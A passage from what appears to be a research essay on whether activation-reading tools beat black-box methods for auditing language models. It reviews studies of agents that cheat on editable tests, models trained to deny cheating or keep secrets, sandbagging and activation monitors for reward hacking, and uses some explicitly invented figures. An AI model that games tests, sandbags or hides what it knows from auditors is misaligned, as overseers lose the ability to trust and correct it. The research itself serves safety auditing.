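The cases must also be independent. Ten patches that call the same helper are closer to one case than to ten. In the HACKTRACE data, 333 attempts with editable tests ended in successful cheating, but they came from 20 programming problems, and three of those problems accounted for 80 per cent of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole problems, not individual attempts.

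### 5. Run controls on the readout

Even a fair comparison doesn't show why the investigator with the oracle did better. The oracle is a language model and might be answering from its own knowledge, from text reconstructed from the activations, or from a giveaway in the transcript. Three controls separate these explanations. Each keeps the black-box answers the same and replaces the oracle's answers with something that shouldn't help.

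| What the investigator gets besides the black-box answers | Accuracy (invented) | What 79% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's answers from the agent's activations | 79% | |
| The same oracle's answers from the transcript alone | 75% | The oracle needs only the text |
| Oracle's answers from the original agent's activations on the same transcript | 75% | The transcript gives away which copy knew |
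| Oracle's answers about a different patch | 74% | The extra material helps whatever it contains |

These results would support the oracle because the gain disappears in every control. The original agent never read the documentation, so its activations cannot contain the knowledge in question.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show why the text-only control is necessary. They tested a verbaliser on facts such as a country's currency. It averaged 64 per cent across six kinds of question using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama itself averaged the same when given only the original text and the question. With Ministral, the text-only control scored 68 per cent and the verbaliser 61. The control is still needed when the verbaliser can't see the text. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct the text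 from a layer's activations, and answers based on the reconstructions were about as accurate as the verbaliser's on most of the questions.

They also shuffled facts to test whether the verbaliser's answers came from the target model or from the verbaliser itself. When they trained a target model on invented people whose attributes fitted their names, the verbaliser named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the attributes and trained a target on the same people, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent. The verbaliser had apparently been inferring the countries from the names. The company's coin toss similarly prevents the oracle from using a helper's name to infer what information a copy had.

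In another experiment, Li and colleagues taught the verbaliser facts that the target had never learned. The verbaliser still gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. None of those answers could have come from the target's activations, though some were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

Checking a tool's readouts in cases where the expected answer is wrong shows how often the tool gives that answer by default. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports this check on models that each had a different target word. Descriptions of one model rarely mentioned another model's word, but "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the descriptions of Qwen models with other target words. A correct "book" is therefore weak evidence that the tool has read the model's internals. Likewise,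 an oracle that outputs "the agent is hiding something" for most patches will be right about many of the copies that knew.

### 6. Vary the obstruction

If the oracle helps because the agent conceals what it knows, the oracle should help more when the agent conceals more. To test this, the company can train three versions of each copy: one with no training to deny cheating, one with a little, and one with a lot. Across the three versions, the best black-box accuracy might fall from 97 to 86 to 75 per cent, while the accuracy of the investigator with the oracle falls from 97 to 88 to 79 per cent. The oracle's advantage would then grow from zero to two to four points, as the explanation predicts.

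Other patterns count against the explanation. If the advantage is still four points when the agent answers freely, concealment isn't the cause, and the oracle may only be reducing the number of questions needed. If both accuracies fall together, the training has also made the activations harder to read. AuditBench's internals tools did even worse, losing their lead as concealment increased. In Pando, by contrast, the obstacle was a shortage of labelled answers, and relevance patching's lead grew as the shortage got worse.

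A study can easily measure whether an activation monitor works without measuring whether it beats a black-box method. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that, in three model families, an activation monitor's scores rose with the share of reward-hacking examples in the training data. This is good evidence that the monitor responds to the training, but it doesn't show a growing advantage over text-based monitoring, because a text-based monitor's scores might rise just as much. The study also treated GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as the truth, so it couldn't have shown that the monitor was better than GPT-4o.

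Detecting that an edge has grown takes more cases than detecting the edge itself. Under the same assumptions, and with different helpers in each version, the company would need about 1,160 helpers per version to tell an edge of zero from one of four points. Using the same helpers in every version would probably reduce that number. With only 600 helpers per version and none shared between versions, finding no growth would be weak evidence against the oracle.

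### 7. Repeat on models trained in other ways

The 600 helpers give the company plenty of evidence about its two copies, but those copies cover only one way of giving an agent knowledge. The oracle might be detecting phrases from the documentation, which a real agent would never have read. The company should therefore train other copies that learn about the helpers by calling them on new inputs and getting nonsense back. It should also start from a different base model and use another method to teach denial.

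An advantage that appears in most of these variations supports a general claim, while one that appears only in copies trained on documentation supports a claim about such models alone. AuditBench's internals tools had that kind of limited success, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many training methods because nobody knows which one best resembles a future model. Orgad and colleagues likewise ask whether a finding holds across random seeds, architectures and model sizes without having to be rediscovered each time. This check is invalid if researchers retune the tool for each new model without also retuning the baselines.

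The company still doesn't know what the real agent knows, so it can't score the oracle on that agent directly. It can still test the decision from the first step by retraining one version of the agent using the oracle's verdicts and another using the best black-box verdicts. It would then count how often each version cheats on new tasks and check whether its ordinary work has suffered. Orgad and colleagues rate this kind of evidence highest for validation. If both versions cheat equally often, the extra four points of accuracy have made no difference to the outcome the company cares about.

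## Whether current benchmark tasks have these properties

In their 2025 exchange about DeepMind's harmful-intent probes, Marks told Nanda that he was disappointed by the practical tasks researchers had used to test interpretability. He thought they had misjudged where interpretability had a realistic chance of doing something other methods couldn't. Nanda agreed that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions. But he also argued that the shortage of good tasks was evidence that SAEs were less useful than people had hoped, since otherwise it would not be so hard to find uses for them. The few practical successes of SAEs seemed to him contrived or confined to discovery.

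These views lead to different predictions about tasks that meet one of the five conditions. If a poor choice of tasks explains the failures, internals methods should start to beat black-box methods on such tasks. If they still lose, the methods are more likely at fault. Nanda has since advised two relevant studies that compare fine-tuned models with their originals, and Marks has supervised a relevant test on behaviours that nobody had planted.

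### Steering towards a named concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma models include a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to unrelated requests. For each of 500 concepts, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that included the concept, and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary replies served as negative examples. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the training set for a concept cost less than a cent.

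A language model scored every steered reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it answered the request ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

A reply that scores 2 for the concept and 1 for each of the others gets 1.2 overall, and a reply that ignores the request gets zero however well it covers the concept. Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. SAEs were not competitive. Only one internals method came close to prompting and fine-tuning, a new one that learned a single direction per concept from the labelled examples.

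None of the five conditions holds in this task. Anyone who can name the concept can put it in a prompt, examples are very easy to produce, and a reader can see whether the model has complied. Marks's argument would predict the result. Wu and colleagues wanted alternatives to prompting and fine-tuning because jailbreaks can defeat a prompt and fine-tuning depends on good data, but the benchmark tests neither problem. The result is therefore evidence against steering as a general substitute for prompting, but we can learn little from it about cases where prompting fails.

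On a second task, recognising whether a text contains the concept, simple internals methods did best, including the difference between average activations. The data may have favoured them, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones. A method that learns from labels could therefore rely partly on which model wrote the text, while a judge given only the concept's name could not. Any such advantage was limited because the test also included harder negatives, in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense.

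Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This suggests that the original failure came partly from choosing the wrong feature for a concept. The result doesn't show an advantage for SAEs, because fine-tuning could use the same supervision, and prompting had already beaten fine-tuning on this benchmark.

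### Questions that the text already answers

Early tests of activation verbalisers have the same weakness, since Li and colleagues found that reading the original text works about as well. Patchscopes, one of the methods they tested, inserts a single activation into a new prompt and lets the model continue. This is done once per layer, and the result counts as correct if any attempt contains the answer. Even with this generous scoring, Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent on Llama, compared with 64 per cent for the model that read only the text.

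In the shuffled-facts experiments, Li and colleagues also built a version in which both the people and their attributes were invented. Neither names nor general knowledge could help the verbalisers, so the answers could come only from the target model's internals. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the facts, but both verbalisers scored zero on all six attributes.

Teaching the verbaliser facts about the same invented world raised its scores to between 15 and 47 per cent, but it scored about the same on a target model that had never learned those facts. A Ministral model trained on Llama's activations did no better, scoring at most 20 per cent on any of the ordinary fact questions.

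Activation oracles have since recovered some facts about invented people, but simply asking the open models worked much better.

### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

To make a model organism, researchers usually fine-tune an ordinary model on thousands of texts about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this changes the model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the subject. They ran 33 model organisms and the corresponding original models on 10,000 web texts. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens $j$, they computed the average difference

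$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\Bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is a web text and $N$ is 10,000. They then looked at which tokens this vector favours, and also added it to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary". When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began a method for baking a cake.

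GPT-5 identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models when it had these readouts and could send five prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original. It did so for 39 per cent with 50 prompts and no readouts. It got most of the details right for 30 per cent of the models with the readouts and 1 per cent without them. The advantage from the readouts is far larger here than any in Pando.

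The black-box agent could have been stronger if it had not been limited to chat. In AuditBench, having the target continue raw text worked extremely well on models trained on documents, and 20 of these 33 models learned false facts from documents. Minder and colleagues' black-box agents also did very well on the six Taboo models, whose outputs openly revealed that they had been playing a guessing game.

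A bigger doubt is that the readouts may have worked because the models overfit, as Minder and colleagues suspected. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the direction $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's. Loss on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models they tried, so the constant signal had helped there. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of the three, so the signal had made those two models worse at predicting it.

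Adding ordinary web text to the training data sharply reduced the traces, even at one web text for every ten fine-tuning texts. When there were as many web texts as fine-tuning texts, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for identifying the broad subject. The extra text also weakened the false beliefs, especially in a Llama model. Training a model to hold conversations, which uses much more varied data, left little or no trace. The large lead may therefore depend on a defect in how researchers make test models, and a developer who trained a model on varied data could not rely on that lead.

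### The same behaviour from different training

By matching how strongly models show a behaviour, researchers can test whether the training method itself affects the readouts. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven methods to train 61 models with about a billion parameters each. For each habit, they adjusted the amount of training so that nearly all the models showed it about equally often when a prompt gave them the opportunity.

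Activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens still each worked much better on some versions of a habit than on others, and the ranking of training methods changed from one habit to the next. In the baking models, the only ones the researchers could check for noise, retraining on the same data in a different order made little difference, so the variation was not mostly noise.

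The most realistic method usually produced some of the hardest models to read. Szablewski and colleagues reran a stage of the original model's training with the habit added to part of the data, instead of fine-tuning a finished model. They also trained 96 student models to pick up a habit from replies written by a teacher model of a different family. An investigator using activation oracles identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3 per cent in students of trained teachers, and 5.6 per cent in students whose teachers had learned from preferences between replies.

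One possible explanation is that a student sees only a teacher's ordinary replies, so it doesn't pick up the odd style of documents written to plant a habit. That would fit Minder and colleagues' account. But their proposed remedy, mixing in unrelated data, did not reliably hide the habits here. With equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, the oracles did substantially worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. Part of the earlier effect may have occurred because the models learned the false facts less well. The later study prevented this by matching the strength of the habit.

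Szablewski and colleagues' results don't measure an advantage over good prompting, because their black-box check had a language model read replies to unrelated prompts, where the habits rarely appeared. A person who asked the Italian-food model what to cook would see the habit without any readout of its internals. The study does show that success or failure on one set of model organisms may not carry over to another set with the same behaviour. AuditBench teaches each behaviour in two ways, which is better than one but still a small sample of the possible ways.

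### Comparing two models by their outputs

Developers often want to know how a new version of a model differs from the old one but don't know what to look for. This problem is close to the discovery tasks for which Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE method with an improved language-model baseline on this problem.

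In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between two models' replies to each of 1,000 real user prompts. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. The SAE method passes the same replies through a separate "reader" model and looks for features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. This method never uses the activations of the two models being compared, so both methods are black-box by the definition used here.

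On 500 new prompts, hypotheses from the two methods were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, but differed in how general they were. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method produced the hypothesis that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method produced the hypothesis that it used more vertical bars and hyphens. For a model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, only the language-model method detected that replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. To show that an SAE is useful for discovery, researchers therefore need to compare it with a baseline that breaks the task into steps, as this one did, rather than one that just asks a language model to describe a large set of texts.

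Neither method worked on a third model, which secretly assumed that its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues checked the replies and found that the assumption never appeared in words. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they didn't test this. Prefill can expose this assumption, as it did in Cywiński and colleagues' models, so it is hidden only from someone who doesn't suspect it or can't prefill.

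### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?*, the study that Marks supervised, avoids the artefacts of fine-tuning by using behaviours that arose without it. Its automated procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), samples 30 replies to each of 4,714 prompts, most of which come from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30 per cent of the replies to a prompt. It then makes several edits to the prompt, collects 30 new replies for each, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks how well these experiments support the explanation of the behaviour.

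In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a value from 2 to 11, not the 2 to 10 that the names suggest. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. After Opus renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made that mistake in one of 30.

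Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because Opus had thought those edits worth trying. The right answer depends only on the measured change in behaviour, not on whether Opus's explanation was correct.

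Another language model, the predictor, reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions it can also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. An activation oracle answers a question about a chosen passage, a natural-language autoencoder describes up to 32 tokens per call, and an SAE lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

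| Predictor | Transcript alone | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers got the same null result on a second target, Qwen3-8B, with and without its reasoning visible. They also saw no improvement when they allowed more tool calls or tokens, or when they had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on improving the prompts and settings. Nor did it help to restore the claims they had filtered out for being vague, being hard to reproduce or changing several things at once.

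### Why the readouts did not help

The predictors did use the tools. With Opus 4.8, each tool reversed between 8 and 16 per cent of the answers, but the corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder mostly moved predictions towards "no effect". This raised accuracy from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had no effect and lowered it from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that had one.

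The descriptions helped in one case, where Gemma was asked which small model to use for a chatbot and recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The descriptions didn't mention that MiniLM can't generate text, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 50 to 25 per cent. In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a streamer, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was drawing on information about famous streamers, which led the predictor away from the right answer.

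The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A language model searched the autoencoder's descriptions for statements that one caused the other, and found them for three of the 479 claims about edits that changed the behaviour (0.6 per cent). Searching every token in the transcript, rather than only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2 per cent. Vaguer hints were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by only 0.001.

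All three tools report what a model represents. In Pando, such tools also added little, and only gradient-based tools helped. The researchers say the connection may be missing from activations, in which case finding it would require the weights or circuits. Alternatively, they say, better tools might still extract it from activations. A gradient-based method would be a natural next test, although it comes close to breaking the rule that predictors may not run the experiment themselves.

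The read-only rule is also the study's main limitation. Predictors could not change the prompt, because that would reveal the answer, or the activations, because that would come close to revealing it. But anyone who can send prompts to the model could make the edit and count the replies, so nobody needs a tool for this task. The rule also excludes steering and leaves the best achievable score unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

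In their post on *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers note that most of these behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and that a plan to deceive a grader might have a clearer representation. Anthropic's published audits also tend to make claims about what a model believed, such as that it regarded getting around a permission as legitimate, rather than predict the effect of an edit. But the researchers argue that such a claim is reassuring only if it implies that the model would have behaved differently without the belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. They add that most such audits don't report how much a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

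The researchers also question whether readouts are needed to suggest hypotheses. They described four odd behaviours that natural-language autoencoders had helped explain, including the Russian reply to an English message, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at each cause. For every behaviour and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers already knew the causes, which may have shaped how they worded the descriptions. Even so, the autoencoders probably saved Claude's developers less guesswork than the original account suggests.

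Fine-tuning did better than the tools. After training on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. To test whether Qwen was using its own internal states, the researchers trained a Llama model on the same claims about Qwen. It did just as well, so the skill seems to come from the training examples.

### Twelve tasks and the five conditions

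The table's columns are five conditions: scarce labels, missing disambiguating data, outputs that hide what the model represents, rare events, and limits on inference cost. "Present" means the condition holds and ordinary effort would not remove it. "Partly" means the condition holds in only some cases, a known black-box method works despite it, or it exists only because the rules forbid the obvious remedy.

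| Task | Labels | Data | Hidden state | Rarity | Cost | Strongest known baseline | Result for internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 classification tasks (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Ordinary probes; no black-box method tested | No average gain from SAEs |
| Steering in AxBench (Wu and colleagues) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Prompting | Behind |
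| Fact questions for verbalisers (Li and colleagues) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Reading the text | Level or behind |
| Professors and nurses (SHIFT) | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Deleting gendered words | Level |
| Pando | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Tree voting; prefill when explanations are true | Up to 3 points ahead; behind prefill |
| Secret-keeping models | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Prefill and related methods | Oracles level or ahead on two of three |
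| AuditBench | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Scaffolded text completion | Behind overall |
| Sandbagging game | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Fine-tuning on one correct solution | Probes right about one of two sandbaggers |
| Traces of fine-tuning (Minder and colleagues) | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Agent that chats with both models | Far ahead, but mixed training data removes most of the traces |
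| Effects of prompt edits (*Would this change your answer?*) | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Making the edit; otherwise the transcript | No gain |
| Rare toxic continuation (Liu and colleagues) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Ordinary sampling | Fewer than half the samples with the best layer |
| Screening Claude's traffic (Anthropic) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Cascade of two text classifiers | About an eighth of the computing cost |

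Internals methods have no advantage where every condition is absent, as Marks would expect. The most dependable gains are in the last two rows, the only ones with a condition marked "present". In those rows, using activations saves samples or computation but reveals nothing that black-box methods could not eventually find. Rarity alone probably explains little of the saving in Anthropic's screening, since the same requests are just as rare for a text classifier. Neither gain requires anyone to understand the model, so neither counts as a success for interpretability in Marks's sense.

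The rows marked "partly" give Nanda's view more support. Several have part of the obstacle that is supposed to favour internals, yet the gains range from zero to a few points, except for the fine-tuning traces. Marks could reply that a partial obstacle is a weak test. No row is marked "present" in the "hidden state" column because researchers must know the right answer to score a method. They therefore plant the behaviour or measure it, and both usually leave a black-box way to find the answer, which the rules then have to forbid.

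Many of these entries are judgements. AuditBench is marked "absent" under labels because an agent can question a model without labels, but someone who counts an unknown concept as a missing label would mark it "present". The sandbagging game is marked "partly" under hidden state because fine-tuning exposed one of the two models, although transcripts and prompts had not. SHIFT is marked "partly" under missing data, but anyone who accepts the rule against collecting balanced biographies would mark it "present". The baseline column is also provisional. In the row on fine-tuning traces, for example, nobody has reported giving the black-box agent the text-completion tool that did well in AuditBench.
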